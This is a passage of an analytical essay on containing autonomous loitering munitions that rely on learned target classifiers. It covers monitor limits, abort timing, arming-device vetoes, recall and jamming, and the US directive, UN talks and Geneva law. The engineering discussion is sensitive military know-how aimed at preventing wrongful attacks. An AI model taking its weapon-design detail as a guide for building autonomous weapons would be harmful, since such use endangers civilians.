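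Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, so better ones probably exist. They conclude that current monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

Better learned monitors would still lack the kind of proof that makes a simple monitor valuable. Littlewood and Rushby's multiplication requires a monitor that engineers can credibly claim is free of faults. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues doubt that anyone can claim this for a learned model, because its failures are too easy to find (*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, 2023).

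The abort logic could instead test a whole stream of images. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that tools that test each image alone are fast but only modestly accurate. Tools that compare a group of images with the training data can be effective, but they have to collect enough images first. A munition could collect them on the way to the engagement area and abort if they differed too much from the training data. This would help in the worst case for a hundred munitions, where the classifier performs badly across a whole region, but not with a single unusual vehicle in a familiar region.

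### A check on the viewing angle

A munition can also check for gaps in its training data without analysing the image. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on public radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Thirty types had training images from two downward viewing angles and ten from only one. The network recognised the ten types 9 per cent of the time when tested 45 degrees away from their only training images, compared with 22 per cent when no type had training images at the test angle. It labelled 89.5 per cent of the ten types' images as one of the thirty better-covered types.

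A weapon's developers could easily create such a gap by photographing tanks from every angle and excavators only from the ground. The classifier might then label an excavator seen from above as a tank, because it has learned what tanks look like from above but not what excavators do. Shaya calls these errors confident identifications, although the experiment recorded only labels, not confidence scores.

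The proposed remedy compares the current viewing angle, which the system already knows, with the nearest training angle for each candidate class, and refers the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The munition has no analyst, so it would abort instead. It has to check every class that could be confused with a tank, because a check on "tank" alone would find plenty of overhead images and pass. The rule is simple enough for engineers to verify, but it can't cover a vehicle missing from the training data.

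A high benchmark score may depend on the terrain around the vehicles in training, so it doesn't show how well a classifier will work on other terrain. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles in a radar benchmark, the network still named the right type 63 per cent of the time from the background alone. On new kinds of terrain, this background-only accuracy fell to 7 per cent.

### What no monitor can do

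If two objects produce the same sensor readings, no software can separate them. Wan and colleagues turn this into a limit on every possible monitor. Consider a tank, which the munition should attack, and a tractor under a tarpaulin, which it should not. Three numbers describe the monitor's task:

- α (alpha) is the chance that the monitor permits the attack when the object is the tractor.
- β (beta) is the chance that it blocks the attack when the object is the tank. Its usefulness is 1 − β, the share of proper attacks it permits.
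- δ (delta) is how far the sensors can tell the two apart. It is 0 if both objects produce the same readings equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same reading. Formally, it is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any set of readings.

They prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

The monitor's decision depends only on its readings, so its probability of permitting an attack can be at most δ higher for the tank than for the tractor. Therefore 1 − β ≤ α + δ, which is the same inequality rearranged.

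Suppose δ is 0.3 and the commander accepts at most a 1 per cent risk of permitting an attack on the tractor. Then 1 − β can be at most 0.01 + 0.3, so the munition can act in at most 31 per cent of the cases where it should. If the commander instead requires it to act in 90 per cent of those cases, the risk to the tractor is at least 60 per cent. Meeting both requirements takes sensors with a δ of at least 0.89. These limits are for a perfect monitor, and a real one will do worse.

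A monitor that never permits an attack has α = 0 and β = 1, which satisfies the inequality for any δ. It makes the weapon useless, but it would score perfectly on a test that used only non-targets, such as tractors. A claim about abort logic therefore needs both α and β, measured under the same conditions.

More information can raise δ. If one look gives a δ of 0.3, two independent looks give at most 0.51, and the ceiling on proper attacks rises from 31 to 52 per cent. A second look from the same side adds little if it produces much the same image. If the sensors cannot detect the difference, as when a tank's crew has decided to surrender but has given no sign of it, δ stays at 0 however many times the munition looks. The monitor then permits attacks on tanks still fighting no more often than on tanks whose crews have decided to surrender.

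Better analysis of the same readings can't resolve the ambiguity. Wan and colleagues identify three ways to deal with it. Designers can rule out the dangerous situation beforehand, which for the munition means clearing tractors from the area. The machine can restrict itself to actions that are acceptable either way, such as continuing to circle. If neither is possible, it has to switch to its fallback.

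### The last moment to abort

An abort must come early enough to change the outcome. The munition travels 240 metres while it breaks off, so in a ten-second dive it must start to turn away within the first six seconds.

The best images come in the last four seconds, when the munition can no longer avoid hitting the vehicle. At 240 metres the vehicle appears 2.5 times as wide as at the start of the dive, and at 60 metres, one second before impact, ten times as wide. A monitor could well recognise it as a tractor at these distances. A slower or shallower dive would let the munition abort closer to the target, but would also give the enemy longer to shoot it down.

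An abort can still stop the warhead from exploding when it is too late to steer the munition away. If the munition can do this up to a fifth of a second before impact, the abort still works 12 metres from the tractor. The impact could still kill the driver, because a 15 kg munition at 60 metres per second carries about as much energy as a small car at 25 kilometres an hour, concentrated on a much smaller area. But it wouldn't spray fragments over the people nearby.

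### Putting the veto in the arming device

Every modern warhead has a device that keeps it from exploding until certain conditions are met. Mechanical versions hold the detonator out of line with the main charge or put a barrier between them. Many electronic ones have no barrier, but they can't fire until a capacitor has charged to a high voltage.

The US Defense Department's fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent unintended arming. Different physical conditions must release these features, and at least one must respond to something that happens only after launch begins. An artillery fuze, for example, may need both the shock of firing and the spin of the shell to arm. The standard allows the safety system no more than one failure in a million before someone deliberately starts the arming sequence. Two features that each fail once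 in 1,000 reach that figure only if they fail independently.

These rules protect the people who store, carry and launch the weapon, but they don't address whether the target is the right one. A designer could apply the same principle to the limits by giving the arming device its own clock and position source, and letting it arm only inside the engagement area and before the deadline. The guidance computer then couldn't set off the warhead outside those limits, wherever it steered the munition. This is a strong way to satisfy the no-bypass condition because the arming device is small, separate from the classifier, and already subject to strict safety review.

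A broken wire lets the attack go ahead if the munition attacks unless a monitor sends an abort signal, but it produces a dud if the warhead stays safe unless the monitor sends permission. Arming late in the dive gives the checks more time, and a device that can return to a safe state gives them even more. Returning to a safe state is easier for a capacitor that can discharge than for a mechanism that has already moved into line.

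The classifier's label should not be a condition for releasing a safety feature, because a tractor mislabelled as a tank would release it too. A separate width measurement could be a condition, though it has the gaps already described.

### Recall by a person

A person can recall the munition because of something its sensors cannot detect, such as a ceasefire or a report that the target's crew has surrendered. No other abort trigger uses information sent after launch. Recall works only if the radio link works, somebody is watching, and the message arrives while the munition can still abort.

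For a munition to turn away during a ten-second dive, the operator's abort command must reach it within the first six seconds. If the video takes one second to arrive and the command takes one second to travel back, the operator has four seconds to recognise a mistaken target, such as a tractor, and press the button. Recall is more useful before the dive, for instance when the munition reports that it has selected a target and waits.

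Jamming prevents recall unless the munition is designed to abort whenever it stops receiving a regular signal from its operator. The enemy could then stop every attack by jamming, so an army might prefer a munition that continues without the signal. In the fictional case the link is already gone, so recall adds no protection.

An enemy could also forge a recall, but this is less dangerous than forging an extension of the time window, because it wastes a munition without causing a wrong attack.

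### Where the weapon goes afterwards

The right destination depends on why the munition aborted. After a low score or an unfamiliar image, it still has its position and the time, so it can climb and keep searching. But it shouldn't get unlimited attempts at the same vehicle, because each one is another chance for the monitor to permit a wrong attack. The munition could mark a refused vehicle as off limits for the rest of the flight, although it may lose track of the vehicle if it moves.

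When the window closes or the operator recalls the munition, the disposal options described for the end of a time window apply. If the munition can no longer determine its position, the least bad option is probably to make the warhead safe and come down immediately.

Stricter abort rules send more munitions to disposal. In the earlier example of 1,000 flights, about 420 hit a tank, 30 hit a civilian vehicle and 550 ended with an unused warhead. A monitor that permitted 31 per cent of the proper attacks and 1 per cent of the wrong ones would cut the hits on tanks to about 130 and the wrong attacks to less than one, and about 870 flights would end with an unused warhead. If disposal failed 10 per cent of the time, roughly the rate of the M85 bomblets in Lebanon, 87 live warheads would be left on the ground instead of 55. Preventing about 30 wrong attacks would therefore leave about 32 more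 live warheads to find and clear.

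## Whether law and policy accept limits in place of proof

None of the main official texts on autonomous weapons accepts limits on a weapon's use in place of evidence of how well it performs. US policy requires both. A United Nations draft called for both until September 2026, when governments removed the words about predictability and reliability. But some of these texts allow a tightly limited weapon to go ahead with less evidence or fewer approvals, and governments, campaigners and lawyers disagree about how much to relax the requirements.

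### The US directive

Directive 3000.09 is the US military's policy on weapons that select their own targets. Under the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), testing and training must give sufficient confidence that a weapon meets three requirements:

- It works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures.
- It completes its attacks within a timeframe and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it breaks off or asks the operator before continuing.
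- It is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

The requirement on time and area resembles the engagement area, the time window and part of the abort logic, but the weapon also has to meet the other two requirements. A munition that always stayed inside its boundary and stopped at its deadline, but often attacked tractors, would violate the directive because it would not be working as expected.

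The Department of Defense's original *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had the same structure, but its wording differed in ways that matter here.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What testing and training achieve | They "will ensure" that the weapon meets the requirements | They "will provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Limits on an attack | Timeframe | Timeframe, geographic area, and other environmental and operational constraints |
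| Failures, in the criteria for approving development | The design minimises their probability "or" consequences | The design minimises their probability "and" consequences |
| Risk to people and objects that are not targets | No separate criterion | The design and the plan for using the weapon must account for it |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Covers the approval criteria, except the legal review | Covers the approval criteria, with no stated exception |

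Tests cannot establish how a learned classifier will behave in every location, so "sufficient confidence" more accurately describes what they can provide. The phrase also leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough.

Under the 2012 criterion, which used "or", the munition's developers could have argued that a small warhead and a tight engagement area were enough on their own because they reduced the consequences of an error. The 2023 criterion replaces "or" with "and", which requires developers to address the probability of errors too. This may have been more a drafting correction than a change of policy, since other passages of the 2012 version already used "and".

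Neither version gives a figure for acceptable risk. The 2023 directive assigns a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it doesn't contain any. It explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, not avoiding all risk by never attacking. A monitor faces the same trade-off between blocking wrong attacks and permitting proper ones.

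The directive's best support for the containment proposal is its rules on testing. Before development begins, officials must verify that plans exist to test the weapon to a standard that fits the potential consequences of an unintended attack. Limits change those consequences, so a munition confined to an empty desert could need less evidence about its classifier than the same munition over a market town. On this reading, limits lower the standard of evidence but do not remove it.

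In June 2026 a presidential order called for an update to the directive. No new version had come to light by early December 2026.

### The UN text

The UN text is weaker because it isn't binding. Governments discuss it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose mines protocol sets the failure rates for self-destructing mines. The CCW's group of government experts works by consensus, so any of the treaty's 128 member countries can block a sentence.

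Limits on use have been part of the group's work for years. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the group had already concluded that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft from December of that year, went into more detail. It would ban the use of an autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It also recommends that states:

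- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make on its own;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects;
- prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for example by learning during the mission;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.

The limit on the number of attacks adds to the four limits. Such a cap prevented most of the wrong attacks in the earlier example of a hundred munitions sharing one bad classifier.

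The December draft presents the limits as a way for the people responsible to anticipate and control the weapon's effects. It separately recommends legal reviews and tests that include realistic simulations, so that commanders and operators understand what the weapon can and can't do. The draft doesn't require the weapon to reach any level of reliability.

By July 2026 the draft UN text included a paragraph on reliability. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it would have states ensure that the functions that identify, select and engage targets are adequately predictable and reliable. That paragraph was the closest the text came to requiring something like certification of a target classifier, and the ICRC urged governments to keep it.

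According to an automatic transcript of the final session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair told delegates on 3 September that some of them did not regard the paragraph's terms as agreed concepts in the law of war. He had kept the paragraph and added clarifications. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The organisation says that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

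The text governments agreed on probably keeps the limits but has lost its explicit standard for performance. On 3 September the chair described one of the measures on human control as essentially in line with the 2023 report, which had called for limits on targets, duration and scope. The next day Türkiye put on record its interpretation of a paragraph about mission parameters, so the paragraph was still in the draft hours before adoption.

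Part of that standard remains. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting held the following week, the chair explained that the report's measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. An army that has not tested its classifier on the relevant terrain would have trouble meeting this requirement. But if a classifier is unreliable, the adopted text appears to require only that people understand this, not that they make it reliable.

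In November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave the group two more years to develop an instrument. According to Anews, a Turkish news outlet, the group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, 70 of them members of the treaty, but the treaty's members decide by consensus, so a majority wasn't enough.

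### Governments that favour bounded use

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, because the law of war already applies to these weapons. It argued that the weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide what form human control takes. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye accepts autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised in advance. It opposes reading the text as requiring constant direct control.

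Supporters of this position can argue that a person who draws the engagement area, sets the deadline and chooses the target classes has made the decisions that matter, much as a gunner has before firing a shell that nobody can recall. Scharre argues more narrowly that militaries could already use such weapons lawfully in places without civilians. Supporters can also point out that people misidentify targets, as US forces often did in Afghanistan.

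The comparison with a shell is only partly right. A shell's likely point of impact depends on where the gunner aims, and gunners know from firing trials how widely shells scatter. The munition selects its own point of impact anywhere in its engagement area, based on a label whose error rate may be unknown. For the comparison to hold, the classifier would need equivalent trials.

Campaigners argue that boundaries are not enough. Article 36 (2025) criticised the UN draft then under discussion because it didn't clearly require users to understand a weapon and its potential effects where they use it. The December draft partly met this criticism, but only with a recommendation. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the experts in March, Stop Killer Robots asked governments to turn the section on testing and legal reviews into binding law.

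### The Red Cross position

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restricts how the rest are used. Under such a treaty, the fictional munition, which attacks armoured vehicles, would be restricted rather than banned only if its effects were predictable enough.

The ICRC had earlier argued that limits can themselves make a weapon's consequences more predictable. This seems to conflict with a ban on unpredictable weapons, because it suggests that an army could exempt any weapon from the ban by restricting its use tightly enough.

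The two views are compatible if the ban concerns a weapon's effects rather than its mechanism. The ICRC gives the example of an anti-personnel mine, which works predictably but has unpredictable consequences. By contrast, the munition's classifier is hard to predict, but its users can prevent many of the consequences. If they clear civilians out of the area and block the road, a mistake wastes a munition and probably hurts nobody, however bad the classifier is.

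Limits give less certainty on an open road, because the planner knows where and when the munition could do damage but not what it will hit. In the earlier example of an unfamiliar valley, the planner expected a 4 per cent chance of a wrong trigger when the true figure was 33 per cent. The UN draft would ban a weapon whose users cannot anticipate and limit its effects. This planner has limited the harm but has not anticipated it.

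The ICRC doesn't rely on limits alone. Its August 2026 paper treats the ban on unpredictable effects and the paragraph on predictability and reliability as parts of one rule against indiscriminate weapons. By deleting the references to predictability and reliability, governments removed the part of that rule that applied directly to the classifier.

The ICRC also wants to restrict these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A civilian bus can become a military objective when soldiers ride in it, and it regains its protection when it returns to civilian use. A weapon that attacked buses based on an old report could therefore strike one that had become civilian again. Tanks rarely change status this way, although a tank that is wrecked or whose crew has surrendered poses the same problem.

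This restriction reduces the number of attacks on correctly identified objects that have become protected. Like any target-class list, it doesn't protect a tractor that the classifier has labelled a tank.

### Whether a class can be a specific target

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, is the main treaty on how armies may conduct attacks. It requires attackers to direct each attack at "a specific military objective" and forbids weapons that they cannot direct at one. The United States and Türkiye haven't joined, though the United States accepts that many of the protocol's rules bind all countries.

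Critics can argue that an operator who sends the munition to find tanks on a stretch of road has chosen a description instead of an objective. The description may fit one tank, several or none, and the weapon determines which object fits it. At the same September session, according to a United Nations transcript, Bangladesh argued that human control should include determining the specific targets as well as defining their category.

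Defenders reply that every working enemy tank is a military objective, and that the law has never required an attacker to know which tank a weapon will hit. For decades, armies and navies have used weapons that find their own targets, including the CAPTOR anti-submarine mine. The UN drafts also recommend limiting target types, which would make little sense if every attack on a type of target were already illegal.

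CAPTOR is a favourable example for the defenders because almost nothing except a submarine could trigger it on the deep ocean floor, so what it would attack was practically the same as what its users meant to attack. The argument is weaker for a learned classifier on a public road, which may label excavators as tanks, and nobody has established what else it would mislabel. The dispute over the word "specific" therefore depends partly on evidence of performance. The better an army can show what its classifier responds to, the stronger its claim that it is directing the weapon at tanks.

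Policy texts use a similar distinction for a different purpose, to decide which weapons count as autonomous. Under the 2023 US directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but tanks in general are not, and neither is a particular model of tank. On 4 September the UN group's chair put on record that limiting a weapon to a category of targets doesn't stop it from counting as autonomous if the weapon itself picks the objects within that category. The munition searching a road for any tank is therefore autonomous under both definitions, but they don't settle whether such an attack is legal.

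Under the US directive, limits on use can exempt a weapon from senior review. A missile that finds its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous, and so needs no such review, if tactics make it as likely as possible that the only targets in the seeker's view are those an operator selected. Drawing a tight area around a formation and firing soon after seeing it can thus replace the approval of three senior officials, though the missile must still be tested. It is unclear whether "only targets" rules out a tractor that the seeker would mistake for a tank.

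Ireland saw a similar loophole in the UN definition, which leaves out weapons that attack a specific group chosen by the operator. It warned that the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the farther it travels. Brazil proposed tying this exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack.

### What the attacker has to verify

Additional Protocol I also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are not civilian. Lawyers can read this duty in more than one way.

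On a strict reading, somebody must verify the object the weapon strikes. The operator can't do this, because nobody knows at launch which vehicle the munition will hit. Only the munition's software checks that vehicle. If the software's error rate is unknown, the strict reading would rule out the munition wherever civilian vehicles might be present, however small the engagement area.

A more permissive reading places the duty on the people planning the attack and limits it to what they could reasonably find out. The scouts have seen a tank and no civilians, the area is small, and the deadline is near. Artillery units often fire at positions they can't see, using reports that are several minutes old. On this view, verification is complete by the time the operator launches, and the classifier is only used to find what the scouts reported.

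Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, notes that the US directive defines an operator as a person, so a person must make any assessment reserved to the operator. This supports keeping the legal duty with people but doesn't settle how much of it they can fulfil before launch.

The permissive reading becomes harder to defend as time passes. On a road where a civilian arrives every 20 minutes on average, a half-hour-old report of no civilians is probably false. An attacker who knows this has verified little about the vehicles the munition will meet. A time window that starts from the last observation helps, and a very short window brings the permissive reading close to the strict one.

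An intermediate reading would let a planner count the classifier's own check towards verification as far as evidence supports it. A well-tested classifier would then itself be a precaution, while an uncertified one would count for little in unfamiliar terrain. The law requires only feasible precautions, but an army can often test a classifier on vehicles like those in the area months before an attack. An army that skipped these tests would find it hard to argue that it had done everything feasible.

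Attackers also have to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the objective is not military. If the radio link is cut, nobody can notice. Supporters of bounded use answer that the same is true of a shell in flight. Critics can reply that a shell lands within a minute or two, while a loitering munition may search for half an hour, and that the army chose that search time.

### Why an area is not a target

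An attacker can't solve the identification problem by treating the whole engagement area as a military objective, which might make any hit inside it seem lawful. Additional Protocol I rules out the most obvious version of this by forbidding a bombardment that treats several clearly separate objectives in a town or village as one.

Land can sometimes be a military objective. An army may shell a mountain pass to stop the enemy from using it, and Britain declared when it joined the protocol that a specific area of land could qualify because of its location. But an operator who draws a line around the places where a tank might be gains nothing by destroying the ground. Even where land qualifies, the civilians and tractors on it keep their protection.

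An engagement area has legal value because it limits who is at risk, which is a precaution the law requires when feasible. It also defines the population the planner counts when judging whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

That judgement also needs the misidentification rate, which is one of the three factors in expected harm. Lawyers can disagree about whether an attack on a mislabelled tractor belongs in this calculation. It could count as incidental harm, which a commander must weigh in advance, or as an honest mistake, which a court would judge by the care taken beforehand. Treating it as an honest mistake is natural for a single soldier's misjudgement. But when a munition type predictably misidentifies 2 vehicles in 100, the errors are an expected result of using it, and leaving them out would hide most of the danger to civilians.

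### Approval with conditions

Governments already approve weapons for some uses and not others. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. A reviewer could therefore find the munition lawful in open desert and unlawful near a town.

Britain's use of Brimstone shows that such restrictions can work. The RAF withheld the missile's autonomous mode in Afghanistan but used it against armoured vehicles in Libya.

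A reviewer who approves the munition only for open terrain needs results showing that its classifier works there. Accuracy can fall sharply on unfamiliar terrain, so the boundary between approved and unapproved terrain has to come from tests. The army also has to enforce the condition. An instruction in a manual works only if an operator remembers it under pressure, whereas mapping software could reject any engagement area outside the approved regions.

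The US directive's approvals are similarly conditional. Three senior officials must approve a weapon like the munition before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before forces use it. The approval covers a particular set of algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. If any of these changes substantially, the weapon needs a new review. The munition could therefore count as a new weapon if its classifier is retrained or if it is moved from desert to woodland, depending on what officials consider substantial.

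Smaller changes don't restart the process, but testers must show that the changes haven't degraded critical safety features. This suits containment, since retraining the classifier invalidates evidence about its accuracy but not evidence about a boundary check or a clock.

In cases of urgent military need, a senior official can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review and its criteria. The 2012 version of the directive protected the legal review from the waiver, but the waiver paragraph in the 2023 version does not. The waiver still doesn't cover the armed services' separate duty to obtain legal reviews, the rules on testing, or the requirement to keep attacks within a timeframe and area. Under a waiver, the services therefore still need evidence, but senior officials don't check it.

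Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks need no senior review if they target objects rather than people. The 2023 version extended this exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

A US memo of September 2026 on counter-drone weapons goes further towards early use by providing for interim, conditional or time-limited approvals. This is understandable, because a base under drone attack may not be able to wait for a complete test programme. Limits also suit counter-drone weapons relatively well. Radar can measure whether an object is heading for the base, operators can watch the system, and the area stays the same from day to day, so planners can learn what normally flies through it. None of these advantages applies to a munition searching a distant road for tanks after jamming has cut its link.

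An interim approval also needs a plan for gathering the missing evidence before it expires. Suppose an army receives a one-year approval for the munition and all 30 of its attacks hit tanks. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate of wrong targets could still be as high as 1 in 10. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100 would take about 300 correct attacks in a row, and somebody would have to inspect every wreck to confirm the target.
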